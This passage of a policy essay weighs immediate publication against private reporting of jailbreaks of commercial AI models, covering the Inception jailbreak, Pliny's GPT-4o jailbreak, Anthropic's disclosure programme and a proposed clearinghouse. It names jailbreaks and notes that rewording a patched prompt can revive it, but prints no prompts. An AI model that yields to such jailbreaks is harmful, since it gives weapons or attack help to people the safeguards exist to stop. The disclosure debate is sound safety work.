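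Publishing immediately puts pressure on companies that ignore private reports. There is good evidence that some companies ignore them, including SpaceXAI's automated reply and the response to Fire and Rokach.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a more recent complaint, from a researcher who worked with the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The researcher reported two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market listing, the researcher tried one of them, called Inception, with the same prompts, and it still worked. The researcher said Anthropic hadn't answered messages about it.

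If the account is right, a private report failed, but Inception was already public. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) had described it in general terms on 25 April 2025, as one of two jailbreaks that affected several companies' services. Public notice hadn't led to a lasting fix either, after more than nineteen months.

Publicity may work better when it embarrasses the company, and a dry technical notice causes little embarrassment. OpenAI patched Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak after people started pasting it into ChatGPT. But even an embarrassed company may block only the wording that circulated on X, and Pliny has said that changing a couple of words often gets an old prompt working again.

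Another argument for publishing is that users deserve a warning. A business that runs a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model could add its own filter or change suppliers if it knew the safeguards were weak, and an NDA may prevent it from finding out indefinitely. This is a good argument for disclosing that a jailbreak exists and which models it affects. The business doesn't need the prompt itself, except perhaps to test a filter, and the prompt could be shared with it privately for that.

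### The case for waiting

When someone posts a universal jailbreak in full, people who could never have found it can use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get chatbots' help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Neither example shows anyone taking a jailbreak from a celebrity's post, and a group that runs its own training may not need to.

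Posting a jailbreak is most dangerous when it works on several companies' models. One company may block it that afternoon while another takes months, and until then anyone can use the prompt on the slower company's model. But a finder who waits for every company to fix the problem may wait forever, judging by SpaceXAI's response to Barton-Cooper. The usual solution in computer security is a deadline, after which the finder may publish even if some companies haven't finished their fixes. A deadline gives slow companies a reason to act and lets quick ones know when publication may come.

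How much the delay matters depends on what the jailbreak gets the model to produce. Showing immediately that a new chatbot will write obscene lyrics does little harm, and readers can check the claim for themselves. The case for reporting privately is stronger when a method gets detailed help with a biological weapon out of a hosted model, because people outside the company can be warned without seeing the text. Waiting helps less with open-weight models, although it still gives other developers time to prepare their own models.

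### Would the new channels persuade a celebrity to wait?

Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme, set up after the Fable 5 shutdown, comes closest to suiting someone who wants public credit. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic keeps much stricter terms for chemical and biological jailbreaks. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since a cybersecurity finding led the government to act. Anthropic might reply that a published biological jailbreak could do more damage than a cyber one, but that doesn't explain why it bans people from discussing jailbreaks it has already fixed.

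The severity scale that Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could make waiting to publish more attractive to people with strong findings. A "severe" rating from the company would earn a finder more credit than a screenshot, because followers wouldn't have to take the finder's word for it. The scale would also discourage people with weak findings from waiting, since they would do better to post on X, where nobody assigns a score.

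FLARE-AI, which researchers at six American universities released in July 2026, is meant to help finders reach the right person. The finder fills in one report and the software passes it to the CERT Coordination Center, which can contact several companies, though they can still ignore the report. Inception shows that going through the center can produce a dated public notice without a lasting repair, so the finder may get credit before users are protected.

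Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearinghouse. It would take reports all year, grade them against one standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish under their own name and pay them a bounty funded by the companies. It would also publish figures on how often each model is broken and how long repairs take.

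Researchers who wait for that kind of credit can still get public recognition. The Hacktron researchers published under their own names and online handles 50 days after breaking into OpenAI, and still got national coverage in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Researchers can also be credited under a pseudonym. In its public catalogue, 0DIN (2026) credits s70rm with a jailbreak that was disclosed on 15 July 2025 and published on 13 February 2026.

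Hacktron's story was unusually newsworthy, though, because three people from a small firm had used one AI company's model to break into its rival. It was still news in September, long after interest in a launch-day jailbreak would have faded, whereas seven months later s70rm got a line in a database.

The clearinghouse would also set conditions that someone like Pliny might refuse. It would check the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak, so a pseudonymous finder would have to trust it with a legal name. Its NDA would let finders outline their work after the embargo, but not publish full prompts or harmful outputs. Pliny dropped out of Anthropic's 2025 challenge because the company wouldn't publish the data, and would probably object to the NDA for the same reason.

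The clearinghouse could solve the timing problem by publishing a dated receipt within a day or two of a launch, confirming that a named or pseudonymous person had submitted a universal jailbreak and that its own testers had made it work. It could publish the rest after the repair. The finder would get credit for being first while the model was still news, and followers would have better evidence than a screenshot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose credit only after the embargo, which is probably too late for someone competing on launch day.

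A receipt might also lead to what Pliny said they feared in July. The think tank CNAS (2026) has proposed that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and respond in proportion. A careful assessment might have prevented the June shutdown. But a jailbreaker who distrusts the government would be giving it confirmed evidence that a model's safeguards had failed, and would have to rely on officials to consider the severity score before acting.
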